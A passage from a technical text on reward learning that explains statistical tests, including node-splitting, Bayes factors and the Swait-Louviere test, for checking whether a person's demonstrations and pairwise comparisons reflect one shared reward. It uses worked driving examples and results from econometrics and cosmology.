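We can also compare the two reward estimates directly. Marshall and Spiegelhalter proposed a method called node-splitting in 2007, and Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, extended it to more general models. The name comes from diagrams in which each unknown quantity is a node. The method splits a shared node into two copies and estimates each copy from separate evidence. For reward learning, the shared weight w becomes w_D, which we estimate from demonstrations, and w_C, which we estimate from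 comparisons. If δ = w_D − w_C, the conflict p-value is

c = 2 × min[Pr(δ > 0), Pr(δ < 0)].

We compute c, which is small when the conflict is large, by pairing random draws from the two posteriors and counting how often the demonstration draw is higher. If it is higher in 95% of pairs, c is 0.10.

The quantity we compare must mean the same thing in both sources. A single weight learned from comparisons is scaled by β_C, but β_C cancels in the ratio of two weights. For example, if the reward for an extra metre of following distance divided by the reward for an extra kilometre per hour of speed is 0.4, the driver would give up 0.4 km/h for one more metre.

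Suppose that, with flat priors, the comparisons give this ratio a normal posterior with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2, while the demonstrations give it mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.3. The difference between the means, measured in standard deviations, is

z = (1.0 − 0.4) / √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.6 / 0.36 = 1.66.

The conflict p-value is about 0.10. If the true ratios were equal, noise alone would separate the estimates at least this far about one time in ten.

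The joint posterior weights each source by one over its variance, which is 25 for the comparisons and 11.1 for the demonstrations. Its mean is (25 × 0.4 + 11.1 × 1.0)/36.1 = 0.58, and its standard deviation is √(1/36.1) = 0.17. As in the flight example, this standard deviation is smaller than either source's, and it would be the same however far apart the two estimates were.

If the demonstrations had given a mean of 2.0 instead, z would be 4.4 and the joint mean would be 0.89. That is about 2.5 standard deviations above the comparison estimate and 3.7 below the demonstration estimate. *When precise inference is wrong* (2026) calls this kind of result a compromise "that neither dataset supports".

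The formula for c works best when the distribution of δ has one peak and is roughly symmetric. The distribution may not have that shape when δ involves a ratio and the weight in the denominator might be close to zero. For such cases, Presanis and colleagues suggest estimating the density of δ and finding the probability that δ falls where the density is lower than it is at zero.

### Comparing several weights

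With several features, checking one weight at a time can miss a conflict. *Assessing tension metrics with Dark Energy Survey and Planck data* (Lemos, Raveri and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a two-parameter example. Suppose we have put two weights on a common scale. Each source estimates each weight with a standard deviation of 1, but its errors in the two weights have a correlation of 0.95. The demonstration estimate is one unit higher than the comparison estimate for the first weight and one unit lower for the second.

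Taken separately, each weight differs by only 0.7 standard deviations. But errors that usually move together can't easily push the weights in opposite directions. The gap between the two weights has changed by 2 units, which is 4.5 standard deviations. To detect this, Presanis and colleagues compute

E(δ)ᵀ Cov(δ)⁻¹ E(δ),

where δ is now the list of differences, E(δ) is its mean and Cov(δ) records its variances and correlations. If δ is normal, we compare the result with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per weight. Here the result is 20 with two degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.00005.

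A joint test can also miss a conflict that affects only one weight. If the two estimates of that weight differ by three standard deviations, testing it alone gives a p-value of 0.003. Testing it together with 19 others that differ only by typical amounts of noise raises the p-value to about 0.11.

If we test all 20 weights separately at a threshold of 0.05, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2017) adjusts for the number of differences tested and the correlations between them. In effect, it compares the largest difference with the largest one that noise would produce. If we suspect a particular feature before seeing the data, it is simpler to test that feature alone.

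### Score discrepancies

Node-splitting can become unreliable in models with many layers, where the posteriors may have several peaks. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem in a model of influenza severity. Their alternative method measures whether the data would favour loosening some part of the model.

To apply this to rewards, suppose we allow a driver's trade-off ratio on the road to differ slightly from their ratio in comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The check then has five steps:

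1. Draw a ratio from the comparison posterior, say 0.4.
2. Use a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1 as the prior for the ratio behind the demonstrations. Fit the demonstrations, and draw a ratio r from the resulting posterior.
3. Compute the score, the rate at which the log prior density of r would rise if we widened the prior. For a normal prior, widened by scaling up its variance, the score is ½[(r − 0.4)²/0.1² − 1].
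4. Compute the same score for many ratios drawn directly from the prior. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the score for r.
5. Repeat with other draws from the comparison posterior, and combine the p-values by a method that allows for their dependence on each other.

If the demonstrations alone give a ratio of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, fitting them under this prior gives a ratio of about 0.88, which is 4.8 prior standard deviations from 0.4 and has a score of about 11. Ratios drawn from the prior score zero on average, and fewer than two in a million score 11 or more, so the allowance of 0.1 is clearly too small. If the demonstrations instead have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the fitted ratio is only about 0.46, and the check shows no conflict with the allowance.

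The method did not clearly outperform node-splitting in simple simulations. Yang and colleagues generated five groups of ten observations each and shifted the mean of one group. When that mean was 15, their more sensitive way of combining p-values gave 0.020, compared with 0.057 for node-splitting. When it was 20, the values were 0.003 and 0.004. In a larger simulation with 30 groups, three of them in conflict, both methods gave the conflicting groups p-values between 0.035 and 0.052.

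The score method also requires fitting the model many times, and the analyst must choose which part of the model to loosen. Node-splitting is simpler for two reward estimates with roughly bell-shaped posteriors. Score discrepancies become more useful when the model has more layers, such as a population of drivers who each have their own weights.

### The Bayes factor for a shared reward

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. Here one hypothesis is that a single reward produced both the demonstrations D and the comparisons C. The other is that two rewards, drawn independently from the same prior, produced D and C respectively. *Quantifying Suspiciousness Within Correlated Data Sets* (2019) sets out the same pair of hypotheses for cosmological data.

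Under the shared-reward hypothesis, the probability of all the data is

p(D, C) = ∫ p(D | w) p(C | w) p(w) dw.

This is the Z of the joint posterior. Under the other hypothesis, the two sources are independent, so the probability is p(D) × p(C). The Bayes factor is therefore

R = p(D, C) / [p(D) p(C)].

By the definition of conditional probability, p(D, C) = p(D | C) p(C). Substituting this and cancelling p(C) gives

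R = p(D | C) / p(D).

The numerator is the probability of the demonstrations averaged over the comparison posterior, and the denominator is their probability averaged over the prior. R is above one if learning from the comparisons made the demonstrations easier to predict, and below one if it made them harder. R is symmetric in the two datasets, so it also equals p(C | D)/p(C). The Bayes factor therefore recovers the sign of conflict that the joint posterior loses when it is divided by Z.

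Handley and Lemos (2019), in *Quantifying tensions in cosmological parameters*, give a formula for R when the likelihoods are normal and the prior is flat over a range that comfortably contains both estimates. For a single quantity and a range of width V, it is

R = V × exp(−z²/2) / √(2π(σ_C² + σ_D²)),

where σ_C and σ_D are the two standard deviations. In the trade-off example, this comes to 0.277 × V. The result depends heavily on the range we choose, even though the two posteriors hardly change.

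| Prior range for the ratio | Bayes factor R | Conflict p-value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 2 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| −5 to 5 | 2.8 | 0.10 |
| −50 to 50 | 28 | 0.10 |

On the conventional scale that Lemos and colleagues reproduce, the first two values are inconclusive and the third is strong agreement. The wide prior leads to strong agreement because, under it, two unrelated ratios would usually be tens of units apart, so estimates only 0.6 apart would be a remarkable coincidence unless one ratio produced both. This reasoning is valid, but it compares a shared reward with two unrelated ones. When someone's words and actions conflict, their two rewards are more likely to be similar than unrelated.

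A more realistic alternative is that the two ratios differ by a modest amount. If this difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the Bayes factor is about 0.7 for any sufficiently wide prior on the ratio itself. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 0.9. Either way, the data barely favour separate ratios over a shared one. We still have to choose how large a difference to expect, but that choice is easier to justify than an arbitrary range of −50 to 50.

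Widening the prior raises R, so it can only hide a conflict. *Cosmic dipole tensions* (2025) explains that an R well below one is still evidence of conflict, provided the prior doesn't cut into the main part of the posterior. Handley and Lemos therefore recommend concluding that two datasets conflict if any reasonable prior makes R much smaller than one. In the trade-off example, even a prior range that only just contains both posteriors gives an R of 0.69, which is weak evidence of conflict.

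Handley and Lemos also define a measure called suspiciousness, which removes the effect of the prior's width. For d parameters with normal posteriors, its logarithm is d/2 − χ²/2, where χ² is the squared distance between the estimates in units of their combined uncertainty. With one parameter, χ² is z², so the log suspiciousness in the example is 0.5 − 1.38 = −0.88. This converts to a p-value of 0.10, the same as from node-splitting.

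Lemos and colleagues compared several of these measures on galaxy data from the Dark Energy Survey and observations of the early universe from the Planck satellite. Suspiciousness and the measures based on parameter differences gave similar results and put the two datasets about 2.3 standard deviations apart. The Bayes factor gave a different result because it depends on the prior. Presanis and colleagues preferred the conflict p-value for the same reason, and because Bayes factors are hard to compute from posterior draws. A Bayes factor for a shared reward is therefore hard to interpret without a report of how it changes with the prior.

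### What a failed check leaves open

A failed check shows that something in the model is wrong, but not which part, because different errors could produce the same p-value. Driver A's comparisons implied an average following distance of 30 metres, but the driver kept only 22. The driver may value distance less on the road than when answering questions. Other cars may have kept pulling into the gap, so that 30 metres was never available and the assumed choice set was wrong. The driver may have been late for work, which the reward has no feature for. Or distances may look shorter in the video clips used for the comparisons.

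Yang and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when studying influenza. Their check suggested a conflict involving the intensive-care data for people aged 15 and over. The cause could have been those data, another data source, the priors, or the merging of age groups in the intensive-care estimates.

Further statistics can narrow the possible explanations. If driver A falls short of 30 metres only in heavy traffic, the choice set is the first thing to examine. If the shortfall is just as large in light traffic, where nobody is pulling in, the choice set is a much less likely cause.

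## Can a difference in noise level explain the disagreement?

A driver's answers may fail to predict their driving simply because controlling a car is harder than choosing between two clips. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work often left the coefficient β out of the formulas, which amounts to setting it to one, or used a single value for every kind of feedback. If the true coefficients differ, a model that assumes they are equal can make extra noise look like a change of preference. The remedy is to let the coefficients differ and then test any remaining disagreement.

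### Why raw weights cannot be compared

Each source determines only the product of its coefficient and the weights, β_D w or β_C w, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose a driver's true weight on following distance is 2, β_D is 0.5 and β_C is 1.5. Fitting each source separately with β set to 1 will give a weight of 1 from the drives and 3 from the comparisons, and that threefold difference comes entirely from the difference in noise.

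*From Weights to Words* (2026) deals with a similar mismatch when it combines people's choices with their verbal feedback. The weights from the choices are on a larger scale, so without rescaling, the verbal feedback would have almost no influence on the combined estimate.

It is easier to see what the two sources should have in common if we use log-odds. The log-odds of an option are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. They are zero when the two are equally likely and negative when the alternative is more likely. For two trajectories ξ and ξ′, the normalising sum cancels:

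log-odds in demonstrations: L_D = β_D w·[Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)]

log-odds in comparisons: L_C = β_C w·[Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)]

A matched contrast is a pair of options whose features differ by the same amounts in both sources. For any matched contrast, a shared reward implies

L_C = (β_C / β_D) × L_D.

We can plot each contrast as a point, with L_D on the horizontal axis and L_C on the vertical axis. If the reward is shared, all the points lie on one straight line through the origin with positive slope β_C/β_D, apart from sampling error.

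Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020) study a general version of this model in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*. The utility function stays fixed while the noise varies with conditions such as the time allowed for a decision. Their model also includes an initial bias towards some options, which can move points off the line. For example, a habit of choosing the left-hand clip might add 0.3 to that clip's log-odds. We can allow for this by adding a constant to the comparison formula, or reduce its effect by showing each pair in both orders.

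A single contrast usually can't show whether the noise level or the reward weights differ. If the log-odds are 1 in the drives and 0.5 in the comparisons, β_C may be half of β_D, or the driver may care half as much about the feature in that contrast when answering questions. The exception is a contrast whose sign flips between the drives and the comparisons, because no positive coefficient can reverse a sign. With several contrasts, a lower β_C moves every point towards the horizontal axis in the same proportion, while a change in one weight moves only the contrasts that involve it.

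Even with many contrasts, we cannot tell whether a driver's answers are noisier or the driver cares half as much about everything when answering questions. This matters little for choosing behaviour, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory is best.

### The Swait-Louviere test

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a two-stage test for comparing choice models whose noise levels may differ. Researchers who combine stated and revealed preference data have used it widely. Applied to rewards, it works as follows:

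1. Fit the demonstrations alone and record the highest log-likelihood, L_D. (From here on, L stands for a log-likelihood rather than log-odds.)
2. Fit the comparisons alone and record L_C.
3. Fit both sources with one set of weights, but let the ratio β_C/β_D take any positive value. Record L_pooled.
4. Compute 2[(L_D + L_C) − L_pooled]. A large value is evidence that the weights differ by more than scale.
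5. If the statistic is small enough to keep the assumption of equal weights, refit the pooled model with the ratio fixed at one, and record L_equal. A large value of 2(L_pooled − L_equal) is evidence that the noise levels differ.

The separate models can always fit the data at least as well as the pooled one, so the statistic in step 4 is never negative. *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) gives the statistic with an extra minus sign in front, but this is only a typo in the formula.

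If the pooled model is correct and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution. As *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) explains, its degrees of freedom equal the difference in the number of parameters between the two models. For K features, the counts are:

| Model | Parameters we can estimate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | K products β_D w and K products β_C w | 2K |
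| Pooled, free scale | K shared products and one ratio β_C/β_D | K + 1 |
| Pooled, equal scale | K shared products | K |

The test of equal weights therefore has 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 degrees of freedom, and the test of equal scale has one. With a single feature, the test of equal weights has zero, which is the same problem as the single contrast earlier. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) gives the count for any number of sources, which simplifies to (T − 1)(K − 1) for T sources with K weights each.

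The ratio has to stay positive in step 3. If a driver's comparisons reverse all the preferences shown in their driving, log-odds of 1, 0.5 and −1 become −1, −0.5 and 1. These points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of −1, so software that allows a negative ratio would fit them perfectly and return a statistic of zero, despite the complete conflict. With 100 choices per contrast in each source and a ratio that cannot go below zero, the statistic is about 50.

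### An example with three contrasts

The table covers three pairs of drives. The drives in the first pair differ only in following distance, those in the second only in how gently the car brakes, and those in the third only in speed. For each pair, the table gives the log-odds of choosing the drive with more of the feature, with the probability in brackets.

| Feature | Drives | Comparisons, noise differs | Comparisons, one preference differs |
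|---|---|---|---|
| Longer following distance | 1.00 (73%) | 0.50 (62%) | 0.50 (62%) |
| Gentler braking | 0.50 (62%) | 0.25 (56%) | −0.25 (44%) |
| Higher speed | −1.00 (27%) | −0.50 (38%) | −0.50 (38%) |

In the third column, every log-odds value is half the value for the drives, so the points lie on a line with a slope of 0.5. In the last column, two points lie on that line, but the braking value has the wrong sign.

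To calculate the test statistics, suppose the observed shares match these probabilities exactly.

| Comparisons | Choices per contrast in each source | Test of equal weights | Test of equal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise differs | 100 | 0 (p = 1) | 6.2 (p = 0.01) |
| Noise differs | 400 | 0 (p = 1) | 24.7 (p < 0.000001) |
| One preference differs | 100 | 4.7 (p = 0.10) | – |
| One preference differs | 400 | 18.8 (p = 0.0001) | – |

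The order of the tests matters when only the noise differs. If we skipped the first stage and tested whether the raw weights were equal, the test statistic with 400 choices per contrast would be 24.7 on three degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.00002. We might then report a conflict between what the driver does and what the driver says, even though the two sets of weights are exactly proportional.

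When the preference about braking differs between drives and comparisons, the pooled model fits neither accurately. With 100 choices per contrast, it predicts that the driver will choose the gentler braking on 58% of drives and in 53% of comparisons, but the true figures are 62% and 44%. It also estimates the ratio β_C/β_D as 0.42, although the other two features imply 0.5. A conflict over one feature can therefore distort the estimated noise level, which is why the test of equal scale is run only if the weights pass their test first.

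Whether the test finds a conflict in the smaller dataset depends on the threshold. With two degrees of freedom, a statistic of 4.7 just exceeds the 10% threshold of 4.6 but falls short of the 5% threshold of 6.0 and the 1% threshold of 9.2. Helveston and colleagues test at 10%, while *Seasonality Effects on Consumers Preferences Over Quality Attributes of Different Beef Products* (2019) accepts a pass at 1% as enough to combine survey answers from different seasons. Requiring stronger evidence of conflict makes it easier to combine sources that disagree. Because real samples would scatter around the exact shares in the example, a test at the 5% level would detect this conflict slightly less than half the time with 100 choices per contrast, and about 98% of the time with 400.

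If the test fails, we can give one feature its own weight in each source and keep the other weights shared. In the example, doing this for braking removes the whole discrepancy, and the statistic of 4.7 now has one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.03. That p-value is valid only if we suspected braking before looking at the data. Otherwise, it needs the same correction for multiple tests as the conflict p-values.

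### A change in scale may not be a change in noise

The estimated scale reflects anything that makes choices more or less predictable. Hess and colleagues found an example in a Danish survey in which 1,725 non-commuters each made as many as eight choices between two trips that differed in time and cost. When they let the scale vary with a question's position in the sequence, the log-likelihood rose by 21.3 units for seven extra parameters (a test statistic of 42.6). The scale fell sharply after the first question, as though people had suddenly become careless.

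The cause was a strong tendency to choose the left-hand trip in the first question. This tendency made the first answers easy to predict, but it dominated them so much that travel time had no statistically significant effect. It then weakened rapidly. A reward learner that accounted only for differences in scale would have treated the first answers as the most reliable, although they were the least informative about time and cost.

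Hess and colleagues tested several other surveys for signs that people tire as they answer more questions. They found no clear downward trend in scale, but in most samples the relative weights changed from question to question by more than scale could explain. Comparisons from early and late in a long session may therefore disagree with each other, before we compare either with demonstrations. Hess and colleagues also note that the test is only approximate when it doesn't account for the same people answering several questions.

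### Comparing ratios

Dividing every weight by the weight of one reference feature also removes the scale, as in the trade-off between following distance and speed. Economists usually choose price as the reference, which expresses the value of every other feature in money.

Helveston and colleagues build the ratios directly into the choice model, an approach known as willingness-to-pay space. The utility of an option is

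u = λ(b·x − p) + random error,

where p is the price, x lists the other features, b gives their values in money and λ is the scale. Each source has its own λ, and a shared preference means that b is the same in both. In reward learning, speed or travel time can take the place of price.

Taking following distance as the reference in the three-contrast example gives these ratios:

| Feature | Drives | Comparisons, noise differs | Comparisons, one preference differs |
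|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler braking | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Higher speed | −1 | −1 | −1 |

We can trace the conflict to braking with these ratios only because following distance was a good reference. If we divide by the weight on braking instead, the drives give 2 for following distance and −2 for speed, while the conflicting comparisons give −2 and 2. Both features seem to have reversed, although only the preference about braking changed. Helveston and colleagues warn of a similar problem with price. If people are more or less sensitive to price in a survey than in a shop, every estimate of willingness to pay changes. The calculation is therefore worth repeating with a different reference feature.

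Ratios also become imprecise when the reference weight is small compared with its error. With 100 choices per contrast, the ratio for braking has a standard error of about 0.24 in the drives and 0.45 in the conflicting comparisons. The error is larger in the comparisons mainly because their weight on following distance is half as large.

As a quick check, Helveston and colleagues suggest plotting the estimated values from one source against those from the other. The plot gives no p-value, but it can show whether the sources disagree on one feature or across the whole pattern. If they differ only in noise level, the points should fall on a line through the origin. Its slope can be any positive number for raw weights but should be one for ratios.

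### Measuring the coefficient separately

If we know both coefficients from other evidence, even a single contrast can show whether the two sources disagree. Suppose β_D is 1 and β_C is 0.5. Log-odds of 1 in demonstrations on the road and 0.5 in comparisons then both imply a reward difference of 1. If the comparisons also gave log-odds of 1, they would imply a difference of 2, and the sources would disagree even though their log-odds match.

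Ghosal and colleagues obtain the coefficients by calibration. They give someone a known reward function, for example by stating how many points each square of a grid is worth, and ask for demonstrations and comparisons that follow it. Since the reward function is known, the program only has to find the β that makes the responses most probable. In their experiments, they used four such functions and asked for five pieces of feedback on each.

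Calibration assumes that people are as noisy when they pursue assigned goals as when they pursue their own. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption can fail for people with systematic biases. The best-fitting β was similar across reward functions for simulated people who gave too little weight to the future, but it varied more for those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For the second group, a value measured on one task was therefore less reliable on another.

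When there is no good estimate of β, Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low value, because a high one makes the program overconfident and leads it to fit people's mistakes. A β that is too high can also make ordinary mistakes look like conflict in a cross-source check, though setting it too low can hide a real conflict.

Payments offer another way to measure β. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) attaches a known payment to each option and measures all other costs in the same currency. One more unit of payment adds one unit of utility, so it raises the log-odds of choosing that option by β. If an extra dollar raises the log-odds by 0.4, β is 0.4 per dollar. Asking people the same question repeatedly also gives evidence about noise.

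### When one coefficient per source is not enough

The straight line assumes that each source has a single β, but some pairs may be harder to compare than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. With one β and one set of utilities, the log-odds of these two choices should add up to the log-odds of choosing KitKat over Fruit Snacks. That implies people would choose KitKat 88% of the time, but they chose it only 61% of the time.

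One explanation is that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit. But Si shows that a mixture of tastes would produce the same figures without any noise:

| Share of people | Favourite | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

In this experiment and another on judging image similarity, Si found that differences between people explained the pattern better than differences in difficulty did.

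As with the two people choosing between gambles, pooling people's data can produce a reversal that no individual shows, even when everyone has the same β within each source. Suppose 60% of drivers prefer driving fast by one unit of reward, and 40% prefer driving slowly by two. If β_C is 3, drivers choose the fast option in 57% of comparisons, because almost everyone follows their own preference. If β_D is 0.5, they choose it on only 48% of drives, because the minority's stronger preference has more influence on the average. Fitting separate weights for each driver would avoid this error.

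Data that link each person's responses also make real differences easier to detect. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 424 experiments in which the same people both chose between gambles and valued them. Using only the share of people who favoured the safer gamble under each method, they could reject stable preferences in 12% of the experiments, even under their strongest assumptions about noise. They then sorted the same data into 84 groups, linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, and assumed that preferences and noise followed normal distributions. With this approach, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups. They stress, however, that a rejection may mean that the assumptions about noise are wrong rather than that preferences changed.

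### How well the test works in simulations

Helveston and colleagues measured the reliability of the Swait-Louviere test on simulated car buyers, whose true preferences they knew. Each dataset contained 1,000 purchases, each a choice from 15 cars, and 1,500 survey answers, each a choice from three. The analyst could see each car's price and one other feature, which was worth one unit of money to buyers in the market. Purchases also depended on a feature the analyst couldn't see, such as styling.

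They varied how much people valued the visible feature in the survey (half, the same as, or twice its market value) and whether styling in the market was unrelated to price or better in more expensive cars. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each of the six combinations and ran the test at the 10% level. They then repeated this with all 1,000 purchases made from a single set of 15 cars.

| Survey value of the feature | Styling and price | Rejected, new cars for every purchase | Rejected, same cars for every purchase |
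|---|---|---|---|
| Half the market value | Unrelated | 100% | 88% |
| Same as the market value | Unrelated | 11% | 81% |
| Twice the market value | Unrelated | 100% | 92% |
| Half the market value | Related | 100% | 97% |
| Same as the market value | Related | 100% | 85% |
| Twice the market value | Related | 12% | 80% |

When every purchase involves new cars and styling is unrelated to price, the test works as intended. It rejects agreement in 11% of datasets when the preferences are the same, close to the 10% the threshold allows, and in every dataset when they differ.

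If styling is related to price, the test also rejects agreement in every dataset when people answer the survey with their true market preferences. The analyst can't see that expensive cars look better. In this simulation, an extra unit of price brings, on average, styling worth half a unit, so buyers seem to dislike price only half as much as they do, and the other feature seems worth about twice its true value. The two estimates do differ, but the difference comes from leaving styling out of the model of purchases.

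Combining the sources can improve the estimate even when the test rejects pooling. When the survey understated the feature's value and the purchases overstated it, the test rejected pooling every time, but the two errors partly cancelled and the pooled estimate was closer to the truth than either separate estimate.

### Many choices from the same options

When every simulated buyer chose from the same 15 cars, the test rejected true agreement in 81% of datasets because styling affected all 1,000 purchases in the same way. If one car happened to look good, it sold well every time, and the model attributed those sales to its price and visible feature. The chi-squared threshold assumes that errors in different choices are independent, so it treats the purchases as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence about the feature's value. Helveston and colleagues found that false rejections became rarer as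 they spread the 1,000 purchases over more sets of cars. Collecting more purchases from the same set would not have fixed the false rejections.

Demonstrations from a single environment may cause a similar error. Helveston and colleagues simulated car purchases, not robots or drivers, so this is an analogy and the 81% would not carry over. Suppose we record someone driving on one road, where a pothole in the fast lane lowers the log-odds of choosing that lane by 0.5, and the reward has no feature for potholes. The standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 with 100 drives and 0.02 with 10,000, so the pothole's effect grows from 2.5 standard errors to 25. More drives on that road would make us more confident that the driver dislikes speed, when they only dislike the pothole.

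If we instead recorded drives on 100 roads, each with its own unrecorded quirks of about the same size, the quirks would partly cancel, and their average effect would typically be about 0.05. They cancel only if they are unrelated to the features we measure. If fast lanes usually have more potholes, for example, adding roads will not remove the error.

Too few environments can also hide a real difference. In another simulation, Helveston and colleagues corrected for the hidden feature by giving each car its own constant, which they could estimate because each car appeared in several choice sets at different prices. The survey still overstated the value of the visible feature, so the test should have rejected agreement. It did so in only 23% of datasets with three choice sets of two cars each, but in all datasets with ten choice sets of five cars each. Purchases in the smaller design provided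 too little information about the feature's value to contradict the survey.

### Both sources can be wrong in the same way

In the last row of the simulation table, the survey estimate of the feature's value is double the true value because people exaggerate, and the purchase estimate is roughly double because the model omits styling. Since the two estimates agree, the test rejects pooling in only 12% of datasets with new cars for every purchase, even though the combined estimate is about twice the true value. Helveston and colleagues call this case "Wrong in the Same Way" and note that plotting one set of estimates against the other may not reveal it either.

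A reward learner could make this mistake if both kinds of evidence came from the same simulator. Suppose the fast lane in the simulator is always the smoothest, and the reward has a feature for speed but none for smoothness. A driver who cares only about a smooth ride will use the fast lane and prefer clips of cars in it. The rewards learned from both sources will have a positive weight on speed, the ratios will match, and the test will pass at any sample size. A car trained on the combined reward would drive fast on a rough road, where this driver would rather slow down. Collecting drives and comparisons on roads where the fast lane is rough would reveal the mistake, because speed would no longer predict smoothness.

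## How much disagreement should ordinary noise produce?

The simplest way to measure noise is to ask the same person the same question twice. This requires no reward function, so a missing feature or a wrong choice set can't distort the result.

### The arithmetic of repeated answers

Suppose each answer departs from the person's real preference with probability e, independently of the other answer. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

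agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

With e = 0.1, agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. Even a model that knew the person's preference on every pair would match only 90% of their single answers. This is the noise ceiling, the best predictive score that any model could reach. Its average log score is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.33 nats, not zero. If we observe agreement a, we can solve for the error rate:

e = [1 − √(2a − 1)] / 2.

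*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people ask a chatbot questions and compare two answers to each, where only one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their first choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%, which implies e = 0.2 and a ceiling of 80%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called the preferred answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The paper's reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. Noise in people's choices could therefore account for more than half of the model's apparent errors on these pairs.

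These ceilings are rough. With 75 repeats, sampling error alone could put the overall ceiling between 69% and 88%. The formula also assumes that every pair has the same error rate. If half the pairs were obvious and half were toss-ups, agreement and the true ceiling would both be 75%, but the formula would give 85%. As long as no error rate exceeds one half, the true ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the formula's value, which here are 68% and 80%.

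Agreement between different people is a poor substitute, because it mixes noise with differences in taste. It is also easy to miscalculate. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers judge each pair of AI-generated graphics, gives a ceiling of 0.741 for how accurately one rater can match the other four. But its formula divides the number of majority votes by five, which counts each rater as part of the majority they are compared with. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69 on average. Estimates can also be too low. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that four common methods can underestimate how well a model could predict brain recordings.

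### How far noise can move a choice share

Suppose a driver wants to go fast in 73% of situations. If the driver's answers flip with probability e, the share of answers favouring fast is

observed share = ½ + (1 − 2e)(0.73 − ½).

At e = 0.2, this share is 64%. Symmetric flips move the share towards one half, but cannot move it past that point unless the driver is wrong more often than right.

The measured error rate therefore limits how much disagreement noise can explain. If repeated comparisons agree 82% of the time, the error rate e is 0.1, and noise can lower the share favouring fast from 73% to 68%. If only 55% of the comparisons favour fast, e would have to be 0.39 for noise to explain the gap, and repeated comparisons would then agree only 52% of the time. The drives have errors too, so we should correct both shares by dividing each one's distance from one half by 1 − 2e, using the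 e for that source. If the person has one preference and the situations match, the corrected shares should be equal apart from sampling error.

Unlike a low β, a constant flip rate e caps every choice probability at 1 − e, so it weakens strong preferences more than mild ones. At e = 0.2, log-odds of 1 become 0.57 and log-odds of 3 become 1.22. In the scale test, this uneven shrinkage could look like a change in preference.

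### Repeating a demonstration

For demonstrations, the equivalent is to have the person repeat the same task, for instance by driving the same simulated road in the same traffic. If we record a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the driver overtakes, the arithmetic is the same. For a quantity like following distance, half the average squared difference between two attempts estimates the noise variance.

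Suppose repeated drives through the same situation vary with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and drives across all situations vary with a standard deviation of 12.5 metres. The variances are 100 and 156, so 36% of the variance depends on the situation. A perfect model's predictions would correlate at 0.6, the square root of 0.36, with single drives. Averaging four drives through each situation would raise the 36% share to 69%.

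Repeats reveal only errors that vary between attempts. If a driver skids at the same bend every time, the skid will look like a preference. Practice may also make the second attempt better than the first, and a shift in the average between first and second attempts is a sign of this learning.

### Telling noise from conflict

Four observable marks help to separate noise from conflict, but each can mislead.

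| Mark | Noise alone | Systematic conflict | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on features | After correction for noise, no gap in any type of situation | The gap follows a feature, such as heavy traffic | A feature can make choices harder, which raises the error rate without changing the preference |
| Persistence with more data | The corrected gap shrinks towards zero | The corrected gap settles at a fixed size | A wrong model of the person also leaves a lasting gap |
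| Sign reversal | Both shares stay on the same side of one half | The shares can fall on opposite sides | Errors may be more common for one preference than the other, or the data may mix different people |
| Stability on retest | Answers vary between repeats | Each source agrees with itself but not with the other | People may remember their answers, repeat a mistake or change their minds |

Economists have long argued over sign reversals in choices between gambles, and have tested them extensively. In one version, people first choose between 16 francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs. Both probabilities are then divided by four, so people choose between a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21. Someone who maximises expected utility should choose the safer option both times or neither time, but many people take the certain 16 francs and then the riskier gamble.

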